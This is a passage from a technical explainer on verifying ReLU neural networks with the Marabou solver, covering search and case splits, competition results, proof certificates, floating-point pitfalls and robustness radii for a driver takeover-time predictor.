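The choice of which ReLU to split on affects how many splits the solver needs. Suppose the query had been whether y can reach 1.2. Splitting on ReLU(x) would still settle it, since y is at most 1 in both halves. After a split on ReLU(x + 1), the triangles in the active half would allow y to reach 4/3, so the solver would have to split again. In a large network, a run of poor choices can create many times more work. Marabou picks the ReLU that it estimates will have the largest effect on the DeepSoI sum.

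The splits form a tree. Marabou follows one branch until it finds a counterexample or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it backtracks by restoring the earlier bounds and trying the other half of the most recent unfinished split.

### Running on several processors

The branches of the tree don't depend on one another, so several processors can work on them in parallel. In its split-and-conquer mode, Marabou divides the query into parts, assigns them to idle processors, and divides a part again if necessary. By default, it splits the input ranges if the network has ten or fewer inputs, and otherwise splits on ReLUs. The takeover predictor has more than ten inputs, so Marabou would split on ReLUs.

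Marabou also has a portfolio mode, in which every processor works on the same query with a different random seed. Because DeepSoI makes random choices, one processor may finish sooner than the others. Users who have Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, can use it instead of Marabou's own search once Marabou has computed the bounds. According to the Marabou 2.0 team, Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries.

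### Why the search is complete, and why it can take so long

For ReLU networks, Marabou's search is complete, meaning that it always reaches SAT or UNSAT given enough time. Each split fixes the phase of at least one more ReLU, and a network has only finitely many. At worst, a branch continues until every phase is fixed. The relaxation is then exact, and the simplex method can decide what remains, provided that its rule for choosing pivots prevents cycling.

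This argument assumes exact arithmetic, but Marabou, like most software, rounds its numbers. This is one reason it can also produce certificates for separate checking. The argument also fails for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce a curve. Marabou accepts some of these functions but can only approximate them more and more closely.

Answering a query may take a very long time, because the problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. A solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but every known method for finding one is slow in the worst case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

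A standard example is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". ReLUs can express this puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let each input range from 0 to 1. The expression

A − ReLU(2A − 1)

is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero rules out all the intermediate values. The condition "A or B or not C" then becomes

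1 − ReLU(C − A − B)

which equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false. If a verifier could quickly tell whether all such expressions can equal 1 together, it could quickly solve any puzzle of this kind. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, actually includes 100 queries built from such puzzles, half of them satisfiable, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers know the right answers in advance and can use them to catch verifiers that make mistakes.

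### What drives the running time

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and typical queries can be much easier. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during the search.

How hard a query is usually depends most on the number of ReLUs that bound propagation leaves undecided, which can be far smaller than the total. A small box around one driver's data may leave only a few neurons undecided, while a wide box may leave nearly all of them undecided. One set of queries in VNN-COMP uses a program called ReluSplitter to make the same property harder to prove, by rewriting a network so that it has more undecided neurons but computes the same function.

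A true property can also take a lot of computation to prove if the network only just satisfies it. In the example, the linear program alone would rule out an output of 2.1, but ruling out 1.5 requires a split. The solver can return SAT as soon as it finds one counterexample, but it must close every branch before it can return UNSAT.

Running times are hard to predict even for networks of the same size. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists times for networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which have 300 ReLUs each. Marabou took between 8 and 53 seconds on each of the first 45 queries, all of them UNSAT. It answered many of the SAT queries in about 1 second but needed 92 seconds for one. It failed to solve another within the limit of about two minutes, although the verifier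 nnenum found a counterexample in just over a second.

### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

The ACAS Xu networks were also the first large test of Reluplex. Earlier dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, unless they made simplifying assumptions. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 ACAS Xu networks and proved several properties, including that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

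Marabou followed in 2019 as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. It had its own solver for linear programs and handled maximum functions as well as ReLUs, but it made only limited use of the network's layered structure. Marabou 2.0, from 2024, added DeepSoI and the bound propagation described above, along with support for more than ten kinds of nonlinear function.

The team compared version 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications. Each run had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and a one-hour time limit. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 megabytes for the early version.

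These gains are large but uneven. The new version didn't reach a twofold speed-up on the other 317 queries (43% of the total). The queries also came from earlier projects that had used Marabou, so they may suit it better than a random selection would.

### Reusing conflicts between queries

Engineers usually run more than one query on a network. For example, they run a series of queries on boxes of different sizes to find how far an input can move before the label changes. Marabou normally starts each query from scratch.

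In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed Marabou so that it stores conflicts, which are combinations of phases it has already shown to be impossible. In the example, the solver finds that y cannot reach 1.5 while ReLU(x) is inactive and x lies between −2 and 2. This must also hold if x lies between −1 and 1, or if the target rises to 1.8, but it may not hold for a wider range of x. The solver can therefore reuse a conflict only when the new query has the same or a smaller input region and the same or stricter output conditions. Reuse would not help with a series of queries in which each input box is larger than the last.

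The method stores conflicts in a separate Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver, which can rule out a branch immediately or show that one assumption about a ReLU implies another.

The team first tested it by finding the largest safe box around each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35. The solver finished 185 images within the time limit, up from 160, but more than 80% remained unfinished either way. The gain was larger on 491 queries about docking a spacecraft, in which the solver repeatedly divided the input region. Average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. Every conflict found in a region remains valid when the region is divided, because each part lies inside the original.

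### Constraints that link several neurons

Another recent change concerns the relaxation itself. The triangles treat each ReLU separately, which is why they allow h₁ and h₃ in the example to be too large at the same time. Constraints that involve two neurons can prevent this. For every x,

h₁ − h₂ ≤ 1
h₃ − h₂ ≤ 0

Adding these gives y ≤ 1, which settles the query without a split. But a large network has an enormous number of possible groups of neurons, and each extra constraint takes time to compute.

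Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore add such constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose the neurons with a rule adapted from the rules for picking case splits. Repeating the calculation in every branch would take too long, so they do it only before the first split, and Marabou uses ordinary DeepPoly afterwards.

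Of 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers, this version of Marabou solved 301 and the standard one solved 202. A version that added constraints for nearly all the neurons solved only 94, mostly because it was slow. The standard version was faster on many easy queries, where the extra constraints weren't needed.

The overall improvement depends heavily on one network, which accounts for 65 of the 99 additional solutions. None of the six networks tested used only ReLUs. Most used a variant that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, and some included smooth functions, so the improvement could be quite different for a plain ReLU network like the takeover predictor.

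### Marabou and the GPU verifiers

Marabou came second in VNN-COMP in 2023, and first among the verifiers that ran on ordinary processors. In 2024 it came third, then dropped to fourth when the organisers corrected a formatting problem that had wrongly penalised another verifier, NeuralSAT. It was not among the seven verifiers ranked in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) or the 13 that took part in 2026.

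α,β-CROWN won every year from 2024 to 2026. Like Marabou, it combines bounds with case splits, but it relies much less on linear programs. The α in its name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which it tunes automatically. In the example, this tuning would find the slope of 0.5 and so match the linear program's bound of 2 without solving a linear program. The β refers to a way of including the assumptions from case splits in the same calculation. Both steps suit a GPU, which performs many similar calculations at once, so the verifier can work on large numbers of cases together.

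The 2024 results are the latest from the competition that compare the two directly. The organisers ran each verifier on rented machines of equal cost, with a GPU for α,β-CROWN and 64 virtual processors for Marabou. Brix and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Queries | Marabou, proofs | Marabou, counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, proofs | α,β-CROWN, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
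| ACAS Xu (186) | 134 | 45 | 139 | 47 |
| LinearizeNN, controllers (60) | 59 | 1 | 59 | 1 |
| MetaRoom, images (100) | 46 | 7 | 91 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100, images (200) | 0 | 30 | 117 | 32 |
| TinyImageNet, images (200) | 0 | 43 | 131 | 43 |

On the ACAS Xu and controller networks, which have only four or five inputs, the two had similar results. The GPU helps most with proofs. On the image networks, Marabou found nearly as many counterexamples but far fewer proofs, and it proved nothing on two of the three sets.

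Marabou also did badly on a set of 1,080 queries about small sentence classifiers, each with 128 ReLUs, for reasons that had little to do with network size. The organisers penalised 402 of its answers because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, which reduced its score for the set to zero.

The GPU verifiers have continued to improve. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition and scored 2344.0. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came a close second with 2278.6. PyRAT came third with 1813.6.

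Even α,β-CROWN, the leader, still runs out of time on some networks. In a separate test on six image classifiers trained to be robust, it failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds each. On the worst of the six, it failed to finish 14% of queries.

The takeover predictor is much smaller than these image classifiers and has a sixth as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network. Its 25 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu, make dividing up the input region less practical. But there is little reason to expect a query about it to need a GPU, because it has so few neurons to split on.

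## Checking the verifier's answer

An engineer can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer comes with no input to try, so a wrong one caused by a bug in the verifier could go unnoticed.

Even a SAT answer can be hard to judge when the output lies very close to a limit. In 2026 the organisers of VNN-COMP re-ran each counterexample in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX networks. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample had to meet all the conditions exactly to count as proof of SAT. If the output missed them by no more than 0.0001, the verifier kept its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to overrule another verifier's UNSAT. Earlier competitions had loosened the limits themselves, which could turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one.

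The competition has no comparable check for UNSAT. Unless the organisers already know the answer, a wrong UNSAT answer counts as correct until another verifier finds a counterexample. Such errors occur even in mature software. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) reports wrong UNSAT answers from four general-purpose solvers, including the widely used z3.

### A small certificate

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou so that it can back an UNSAT answer with a certificate, a proof that a separate program can check. The method relies on the Farkas lemma, applied here to linear equations that have zero on the right-hand side and variables with lower and upper bounds. If no values within the bounds satisfy all the equations, the lemma guarantees that each equation can be given a weight so that the weighted sum of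 the left-hand sides is negative for all values within the bounds. This proves that there is no solution, because a solution would make the sum zero.

The simplex method produces these weights as it runs. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

The query from the previous section can serve as an example. It asked whether y = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) can reach 1.5 when x lies between −2 and 2. With h for each ReLU's output and s for the amount by which the output exceeds the input, the equations are:

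(1) h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ − y = 0
(2) x + 1 + s₁ − h₁ = 0
(3) x + s₂ − h₂ = 0
(4) x − 1 + s₃ − h₃ = 0

Marabou can again split on ReLU(x). In the inactive half, as before, h₁ is at most 1 and both h₂ and h₃ are 0. The weights 1, 0, 0, 0 are enough here, which means using equation (1) alone. Its left-hand side is largest when h₁ and h₃ are at their upper bounds and h₂ and y are at their lower bounds:

1 − 2 × 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5

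This is negative, so the inactive half has no solution.

In the active half, x is at least 0 and s₂ is 0. The first ReLU must also be active, so s₁ is 0. Equations (1) to (3) then imply that h₃ is at least 0.5, so the third ReLU is active too and s₃ is 0. With the weights 1, 1, −2, 1, almost everything cancels:

s₁ − 2s₂ + s₃ − y = 0

The left-hand side is at most −1.5. Neither half has a solution, so the query is UNSAT.

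### The proof tree and the checker

The full certificate is a tree that follows Marabou's search. The root holds the query, each branching point records a case split, and each leaf holds the weights that show a contradiction. The example has one split and two leaves.

Some steps, such as the one from "h₃ is at least 0.5" to "the third ReLU is active", depend on the ReLU function itself and cannot be derived from the linear equations alone. Marabou stores these steps as lemmas. Each lemma records the bound it starts from, the weights that prove that bound, and the rule that gives the new bound. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists eight such rules for ReLUs. None of them covers the slanted upper line of the triangle relaxation, which the previous section used in the active half, so the certificate above does not use that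 line.

Marabou may tighten bounds many thousands of times during a search, and storing a separate proof of each change would take too much memory. Instead, it keeps two sets of weights per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound, and updates them as the bounds change.

The checker first confirms that the root matches the query. At each branching point, it confirms that the branches cover both phases of a ReLU, because a counterexample could lie in a missing branch. It also checks each lemma against the permitted rules and computes the sum at each leaf. Because it doesn't search, it can be a much simpler program than Marabou.

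Certificates can still be enormous, because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. There may be no method that always keeps them reasonably short, and finding one would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in computer science.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them and produced certificates with over 1.46 million leaves in total. Marabou's own checker accepted more than 99.99% of the leaves and rejected 77.

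This percentage overstates the result, because one bad leaf invalidates a whole certificate. The checker accepted every leaf in only 97 of the 113 certificates, or 86%. The team suspects that rounding errors caused the failures. They passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic. It took less than 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that all of them were UNSAT, so Marabou's answers were right even where its certificates were faulty.

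Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the queries. However, the researchers had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with a normal run may be greater.

The proofs do not cover the preprocessor, which ran before proof production began. The certificate therefore applies to the simplified query and not the one the engineer wrote. Preprocessing alone settled the example in the previous section, so a certificate would have left out all of that reasoning. Philipp found a related fault in a general-purpose solver, whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one it was given.

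As of 2024, proof production still worked with only some of Marabou's features. According to Wu and colleagues, it did not support parallel solving, so an engineer who wanted a certificate had to use a single process.

### Smaller proofs and more reliable checkers

Memory is another limit. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, ran 180 ACAS Xu queries, allowing 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours for each. The existing proof mode ran out of memory on 57 of them.

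Their remedy is to delete lemmas that the proof doesn't need. The program starts from the weights at a leaf, finds the lemmas that supplied the bounds, then the lemmas those depend on, and discards the rest. It can delete more lemmas if a sum is well below zero. For example, a leaf with a sum of −2 still gives a contradiction without a lemma that contributes only −1.

| Proof mode | UNSAT | SAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
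|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 82 | 41 | 0 | 57 |
| Deletes unused lemmas | 107 | 44 | 29 | 0 |
| Also deletes lemmas with small contributions | 104 | 44 | 21 | 11 |

Across six sets of queries, the best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but increased the verifier's running time by 7% to 20%. The simpler method solved slightly more ACAS Xu queries.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose merging similar neurons to get a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The certificate then needs two parts, one showing that the smaller network satisfies the property and one showing that its possible outputs do include the original's. They presented this as work in progress and had not yet evaluated it.

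The checker could also contain mistakes. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that rounds its numbers. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement, Imarabou, that uses exact arithmetic. They proved that it applies the Farkas lemma correctly, that its case splits cover every case and that its lemma rules are valid, but they left a proof of the complete checker for future work. On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, Imarabou took about 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker.

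*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes certificates made of exact fractions, which would not depend on any particular verifier.

AI may make verified checkers easier to build. Philipp used AI agents to write checkers for general-purpose solvers, along with machine-checked proofs that the checkers were correct, and found defects in three existing proof checkers. One test exposed a gap in the new proofs. It deliberately swapped two exit commands in a checker, which then printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate but still passed formal verification. The proofs now cover the exit commands.

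### The network that runs in the car

Even a perfect certificate usually describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The computer in a car typically uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The result can also depend on the precision, as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

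The same network can therefore produce different scores on different computers. On hardware that does many calculations in parallel, the order of additions can even change from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier's answer can be correct for the exact network but wrong for the deployed one. They built test networks that behaved differently depending on the precision or order of the calculations, and every verifier they tested missed the difference in at least some cases. They did not test Marabou, but it also analyzes the exact network. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the car would still run a different function from the one verified.

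The team designed these networks to deceive verifiers. In an ordinary network, rounding mostly matters when two scores are nearly equal, so an engineer can build a margin into the query. For example, to rule out the "fastest" label for a slow driver, the engineer could replace s₁ ≥ s₅ with s₁ ≥ s₅ − 0.001. An UNSAT answer then proves that the "slowest" score is always more than 0.001 higher than the "fastest" score. This result applies to the network running in the car only if someone has also shown that rounding cannot change the difference by that much.

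A more thorough approach is to verify the code that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs, and that ONNX files contain too little detail about the implementation. Szász and colleagues expect a sound method to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations and known rounding rules. These assumptions should be realistic for the takeover predictor, which is small enough to run on an ordinary processor in a fixed order.

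### Quantised networks and exported files

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, often as integers, to save memory and time. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as a possible basis for sound verification. It represents fractions as scaled integers, and its rounding errors are bounded.

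But quantisation also changes the network, so a proof about the original may not hold for the quantised version. In the invented network from the first section, "fast" scores 2h₂, and the label is "fast" throughout the box of size 0.24 around (1, 0). At the corner (0.76, 0.24), "fast" scores 1.04 and "slow" scores 1.00. If quantisation changed the weight from 2 to 1.9, "fast" would score 0.988 and the label would change to "slow". The engineer should therefore quantise first and then verify the quantised network.

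The same applies to any other change between verification and deployment, such as retraining the network or using conversion software that combines layers or reduces precision. The scaling constants also matter, because if the car subtracts an average speed other than the one used to write the query, the verified box covers different physical speeds. Comparing the exported and deployed versions on recorded drives can reveal such mistakes, but agreement on those drives doesn't prove that they agree everywhere.

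### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who receives a claim that a network is "verified" should ask for:

- The model file, with a cryptographic hash to show that it is the file in the car, and a description of the scaling and arithmetic used there. If the car runs a converted version, the assessor also needs evidence that the proof still applies.
- The query, both as the verifier received it and in physical units.
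- The solver version and settings, so that someone else can repeat the run and look up known bugs.
- The time limit and the hardware, because a query that times out on one machine may finish on another.
- The certificate for each UNSAT answer, with the name and version of the checker. The assessor should run the checker independently and ask which steps, such as preprocessing, the certificate leaves out. For a SAT answer, the counterexample takes the certificate's place.
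- The list of timeouts, with the region and the forbidden label for each. If a developer reports 95 proofs from 100 queries, the other five might all concern slow drivers.

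## Measuring how far an input can move

A query covers one region of a chosen size. If Marabou returns UNSAT for a box of size ε = 0.1 around a driver's data, engineers still don't know whether the label would hold at 0.2. To find out, they repeat the query around the same input with different values of ε and look for the smallest value at which the label can change.

### Local and targeted robustness

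Let c be a recorded input, k the label that the network gives it, and sⱼ(x) the score for class j at the input x. The network is locally robust at c for a given ε if

sₖ(x) > sⱼ(x) for every other class j and every x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

The robustness radius, written ε*, is the size of the smallest input change that can alter the network's decision. All the features may change at once, whereas the measurements in the next section change one feature at a time.

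Targeted robustness concerns one wrong label, t. It requires that for every x in the box,

sⱼ(x) > sₜ(x) for at least one other class j

The label may change under this rule, but not to t. For a driver whom the network labels "slow", t would be "fast".

At any input, the targeted radius is at least as large as the local one, because it rules out only one wrong label instead of all of them. With five classes, the local radius is the smallest of the four targeted radii.

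### Halving the interval

The usual search is bisection. The engineer needs a size already proved safe, which can be zero, and a larger size with a known counterexample. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) — a study of networks with two-valued neurons — starts from a small ε and doubles it as long as the proofs succeed. The search then goes as follows:

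1. Set ε halfway between the two sizes.
2. Run one query for each wrong label.
3. If all the queries return UNSAT, ε becomes the new lower bound. If any returns SAT, ε becomes the new upper bound.
4. Repeat until the two bounds are as close as required.

This works because a smaller box lies inside any larger box with the same centre. A proof for the larger box therefore covers the smaller one, and a counterexample in the smaller box is also in the larger one. As ε grows, the correct answer changes from UNSAT to SAT and never changes back.

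In the invented network from the first section, the label at (1, 0) is "fast", and the box of size 0.3 contains a counterexample. There is only one wrong label, so each step takes one query:

| ε | Answer | Radius lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | UNSAT | 0.15 and 0.3 |
| 0.225 | UNSAT | 0.225 and 0.3 |
| 0.2625 | SAT | 0.225 and 0.2625 |
| 0.24375 | UNSAT | 0.24375 and 0.2625 |
| 0.253125 | SAT | 0.24375 and 0.253125 |

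The true radius is 0.25, where the two scores tie at the corner (0.75, 0.25). After five queries the engineer has a bracket less than 0.01 wide, but only its lower end is guaranteed.

The counterexamples can speed up the search. If the verifier returns the input (0.72, 0.27) for the query at 0.3, no feature has moved by more than 0.28, so the upper bound drops to 0.28.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues run several queries in parallel to save time. A proof of robustness at one perturbation size makes queries at smaller sizes unnecessary, and a counterexample makes queries at larger sizes unnecessary. On 12 classifiers of handwritten digits, running two queries at a time cut the average wait per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, although total processor time rose by a quarter.

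### When a query times out

A query that times out changes neither bound. If the query at 0.24375 in the table had timed out, the engineer would know only that the radius lies between 0.225 and 0.2625, and could try other sizes in that gap or allow more time. When there are several wrong labels to check, one SAT result is enough to lower the upper bound, even if the queries for the other labels time out.

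Bosman and colleagues define the verification gap as the distance between the largest proved size and the smallest size with a counterexample. They record the lower end as the result, which is cautious but valid. With an hour for each query, timeouts and other failures widened the gap in 61 of 2,301 searches. The problem was much worse for Elsaleh and colleagues, most of whose digit-classifier searches never finished.

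Counting a timeout as a counterexample may make the reported upper bound too low. Counting it as a proof is worse, because the guarantee may then be false. With very small networks, timeouts may not occur at all. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies Marabou to networks with a single layer of 10 neurons, and every query returned a definite answer.

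### The takeover predictor's radii

Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian measured both kinds of radius for the network that predicts takeover time:

| | Any wrong label | "Slow" changing to "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | about 2,500 | 500 |
| Mean radius | 0.0265 | 0.0739 |
| Smallest radius | 0.00011 | 0.0013 |
| Mean time per input | 4.9 minutes | 10.7 minutes |

The largest local radius was 0.658, about 6,000 times the smallest.

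The targeted search took more than twice as long as the local search, even though it needs only one query at each size and the local search needs up to four. This is probably because "fast" is usually further from a slow driver's data than the nearest wrong label is, so the targeted search has to verify larger boxes, which leave more ReLUs undecided.

Other verifiers also have more difficulty when the input is allowed to change more. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that verifying the same network takes longer as the permitted change grows. *FocusBranch* (2026), a method for images in which only a few pixels may change, proved 99.8% of its candidate cases with three changed pixels but 86.6% with five.

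Bisection also leads to the hardest queries, because it closes in on the radius where the network only just satisfies the property or only just breaks it. Queries far below that radius are easy to prove, and those far above it have plenty of counterexamples. An engineer who only needs to know whether the radius exceeds 0.05 needs only one query, on the box of radius 0.05, and can skip the search.

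At 4.9 minutes each, 2,500 inputs take about eight and a half days if a computer handles them one after another. That is acceptable before a car goes on sale, but 4.9 minutes is too long for measuring the radius while the car is being driven, because the driver has only seconds to take over.

### From radii to road units

A radius of 0.0265 means little until somebody converts it into physical units. Take the hypothetical standard deviations from the first section, 5 mph for speed and 100 milliseconds for gaze fixations, and add one of 25 centimetres for lane position:

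| Radius | Speed | Fixation | Lane position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0265 (local mean) | 0.13 mph | 2.7 ms | 0.7 cm |
| 0.00011 (local minimum) | 0.0006 mph | 0.01 ms | 0.003 cm |
| 0.0739 (targeted mean) | 0.37 mph | 7.4 ms | 1.8 cm |
| 0.0013 (targeted minimum) | 0.007 mph | 0.13 ms | 0.03 cm |

Suppose, again hypothetically, that the speed reading can be wrong by 0.5 mph and the lane camera by 5 centimetres, and that the eye tracker takes 120 pictures a second and so times a fixation to within about 8 milliseconds. In scaled units these errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.08 respectively. A box with equal sides would need ε = 0.2, because it has to cover the largest error. The mean local radius is about an eighth of that, and even the mean targeted radius is little more than a third.

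On these assumptions, the typical guarantee is too small to cover ordinary measurement error. Features that average many readings would be less noisy, but averaging doesn't remove the error of a badly calibrated sensor. It would also make sense to give each feature its own limits, matched to its sensor, and run the query with those limits directly. Checking an equal-sided box wastes effort on changes in speed that the sensor would never produce.

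Noise larger than the radius won't necessarily change the label often, because the radius depends on the worst combination of changes, which may be very rare. In the invented network, less than 2% of the box of size 0.3 has the wrong label. *RoMA* (2021) estimates the probability that a random change causes a misclassification, and the noise trials that Bellotti and colleagues ran on their parking network measure something similar. Such a probability is a better guide than the radius to how often a fleet of cars would misclassify inputs, provided that the assumed noise resembles the real noise.

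### Averages and worst cases

The mean radius is a poor guide to the weakest inputs. If 99 inputs had a radius of 0.02 and one had 0.658, the mean would be 0.0264, almost exactly the reported figure. Raising the smallest of 2,500 radii from 0.00011 to 0.0265 would increase the mean by only about 0.00001.

Bosman and colleagues argue for reporting the full distribution of radii. Two networks can have the same share of inputs that withstand a given ε, even if most of those inputs only just withstand it in one of the networks. For 11 of their 12 digit classifiers, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values that pulls the mean above the median. The takeover radii may or may not follow the same distribution, but their range suggests percentiles would be more informative than a mean. The most useful single figure would be the share of inputs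 whose radius is below the sensor noise.

Some tiny radii are unavoidable because takeover time is continuous and the classes divide it at fixed limits. If one limit is at 2,600 milliseconds, a driver who needs 2,599 belongs in one class and a driver who needs 2,601 in the next. Any accurate classifier must change its label somewhere between such drivers, so a radius of 0.00011 may only mean that the driver is near a limit. This doesn't explain the smallest targeted radius, because "slow" and "fast" are not neighbouring classes. If moving every feature by about a thousandth of a standard deviation can change the label from one to the other, the network is behaving erratically near that input.

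### A stable label can be wrong

Local robustness compares the network's label at x with its label at c and does not use the driver's real takeover time. A large radius is therefore bad when the label at c is wrong. For example, if the network labels a slow driver "fast" and the radius is 0.5, Marabou has proved that the network makes the same mistake for every input in a large box.

Bosman and colleagues avoid this confusion by measuring only images that the network classifies correctly. The takeover predictor is right about 86% of the time, so in a random sample of 2,500 inputs, about 350 radii would measure the stability of a wrong answer.

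The targeted results also leave out the drivers most at risk, those who are truly slow but whom the network already labels "fast". Such a driver has a targeted radius of zero, and the smallest radius in the results is above zero, so the network labelled none of the 500 inputs "fast". To find out how common these drivers are, engineers have to compare the labels with recorded takeover times.

### Between the data points

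Each radius also applies only to the box around its own input. With 25 features, if all 2,500 boxes had the mean radius, together they would fill at most about 10⁻³⁶ of the region within one standard deviation of the average in every feature. Real drives occupy only a small part of that region, so this fraction exaggerates the problem, but the next driver's data may still fall outside every verified box.

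One response is to build larger regions around groups of similar inputs, and another is to accept a statistical claim. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) uses local checks on a sufficiently large random sample to derive a probabilistic guarantee for the whole network. It draws on theory about how many points the sample needs to include at least one from every region of a certain kind whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

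Such claims depend on how the inputs were sampled, as a simpler calculation shows. None of the 2,500 radii was below 0.0001. If the inputs were independent random draws, an engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.12% of similar inputs have a radius below that. But if the inputs came from the driving study described earlier, which had 765 takeover situations and 17 drivers, many of them share a situation, so they are not independent. The calculation also would not apply to a driver outside the study.

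### Retraining on counterexamples

Each SAT answer includes a specific input on which the network changes its label. In counterexample-guided retraining, the engineer adds that input to the training data with the correct label, retrains the network and repeats the queries. Elsaleh and colleagues tested their method on spacecraft queries from a loop of this kind, which produced 680 queries during the training of one safety certificate.

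Giving a counterexample the label of the nearby recorded input is reasonable if that label is correct and the change is within sensor error. Near the boundary between two classes, the counterexample's new label may be better. If the counterexample combines features in a way that no real drive could, training on it may reduce accuracy on real drivers without any benefit.

The repair loop is also not guaranteed to end in general. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that such repair succeeds in experiments and proves that it terminates for some restricted problems. The paper also proves that the loop can run forever in a more general setting. It leaves open whether the loop always terminates for robustness over boxes, the case that matters here.

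The measured effects come mostly from adversarial training, a similar method that finds difficult examples with fast attacks during training rather than with a verifier. Bosman and colleagues tested it on classifiers of digits, everyday objects and German road signs, and the verified radii increased significantly in most cases. They also cite earlier findings that robust training often lowers accuracy, and that simply adding adversarial examples to the data can make a network overfit to them.

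Bosman and colleagues report that verification took more computation after adversarial training, whereas *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* reports that networks trained for more robustness were faster to verify. The two results may be compatible, because the second holds ε fixed, while a search for the radius tests larger boxes as the network becomes more robust.

The invented network shows how a larger radius can make a car less safe. Suppose retraining changes the score for "fast" from 2h₂ to 3h₂. The radius around the fast driver at (1, 0) grows from 0.25 to 0.33, but the boundary also moves past a slow driver at (1, 0.4), who is travelling at 45 mph with fixations of 440 milliseconds. The original network correctly labelled this driver slow, scoring "slow" at 1.4 and "fast" at 1.2. The retrained network scores "fast" at 1.8, so it labels the driver fast.

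After each round, the engineer therefore needs to count the slow drivers labelled "fast" again, on recordings that played no part in the retraining.

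## Finding which inputs matter most

A robustness radius measures how far all the features can change at once without changing the label, but it doesn't identify which feature is responsible when the label does change. An engineer deciding which sensor to improve, or suspecting that a network relies on a quirk of its training data, needs to study the features separately. Sensitivity analysis does this by varying one feature while holding the others at their recorded values.

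### One feature at a time

Let c be a recorded input. To test feature i at size δ, the engineer gives Marabou the region

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ δ, with xⱼ = cⱼ for every other feature j

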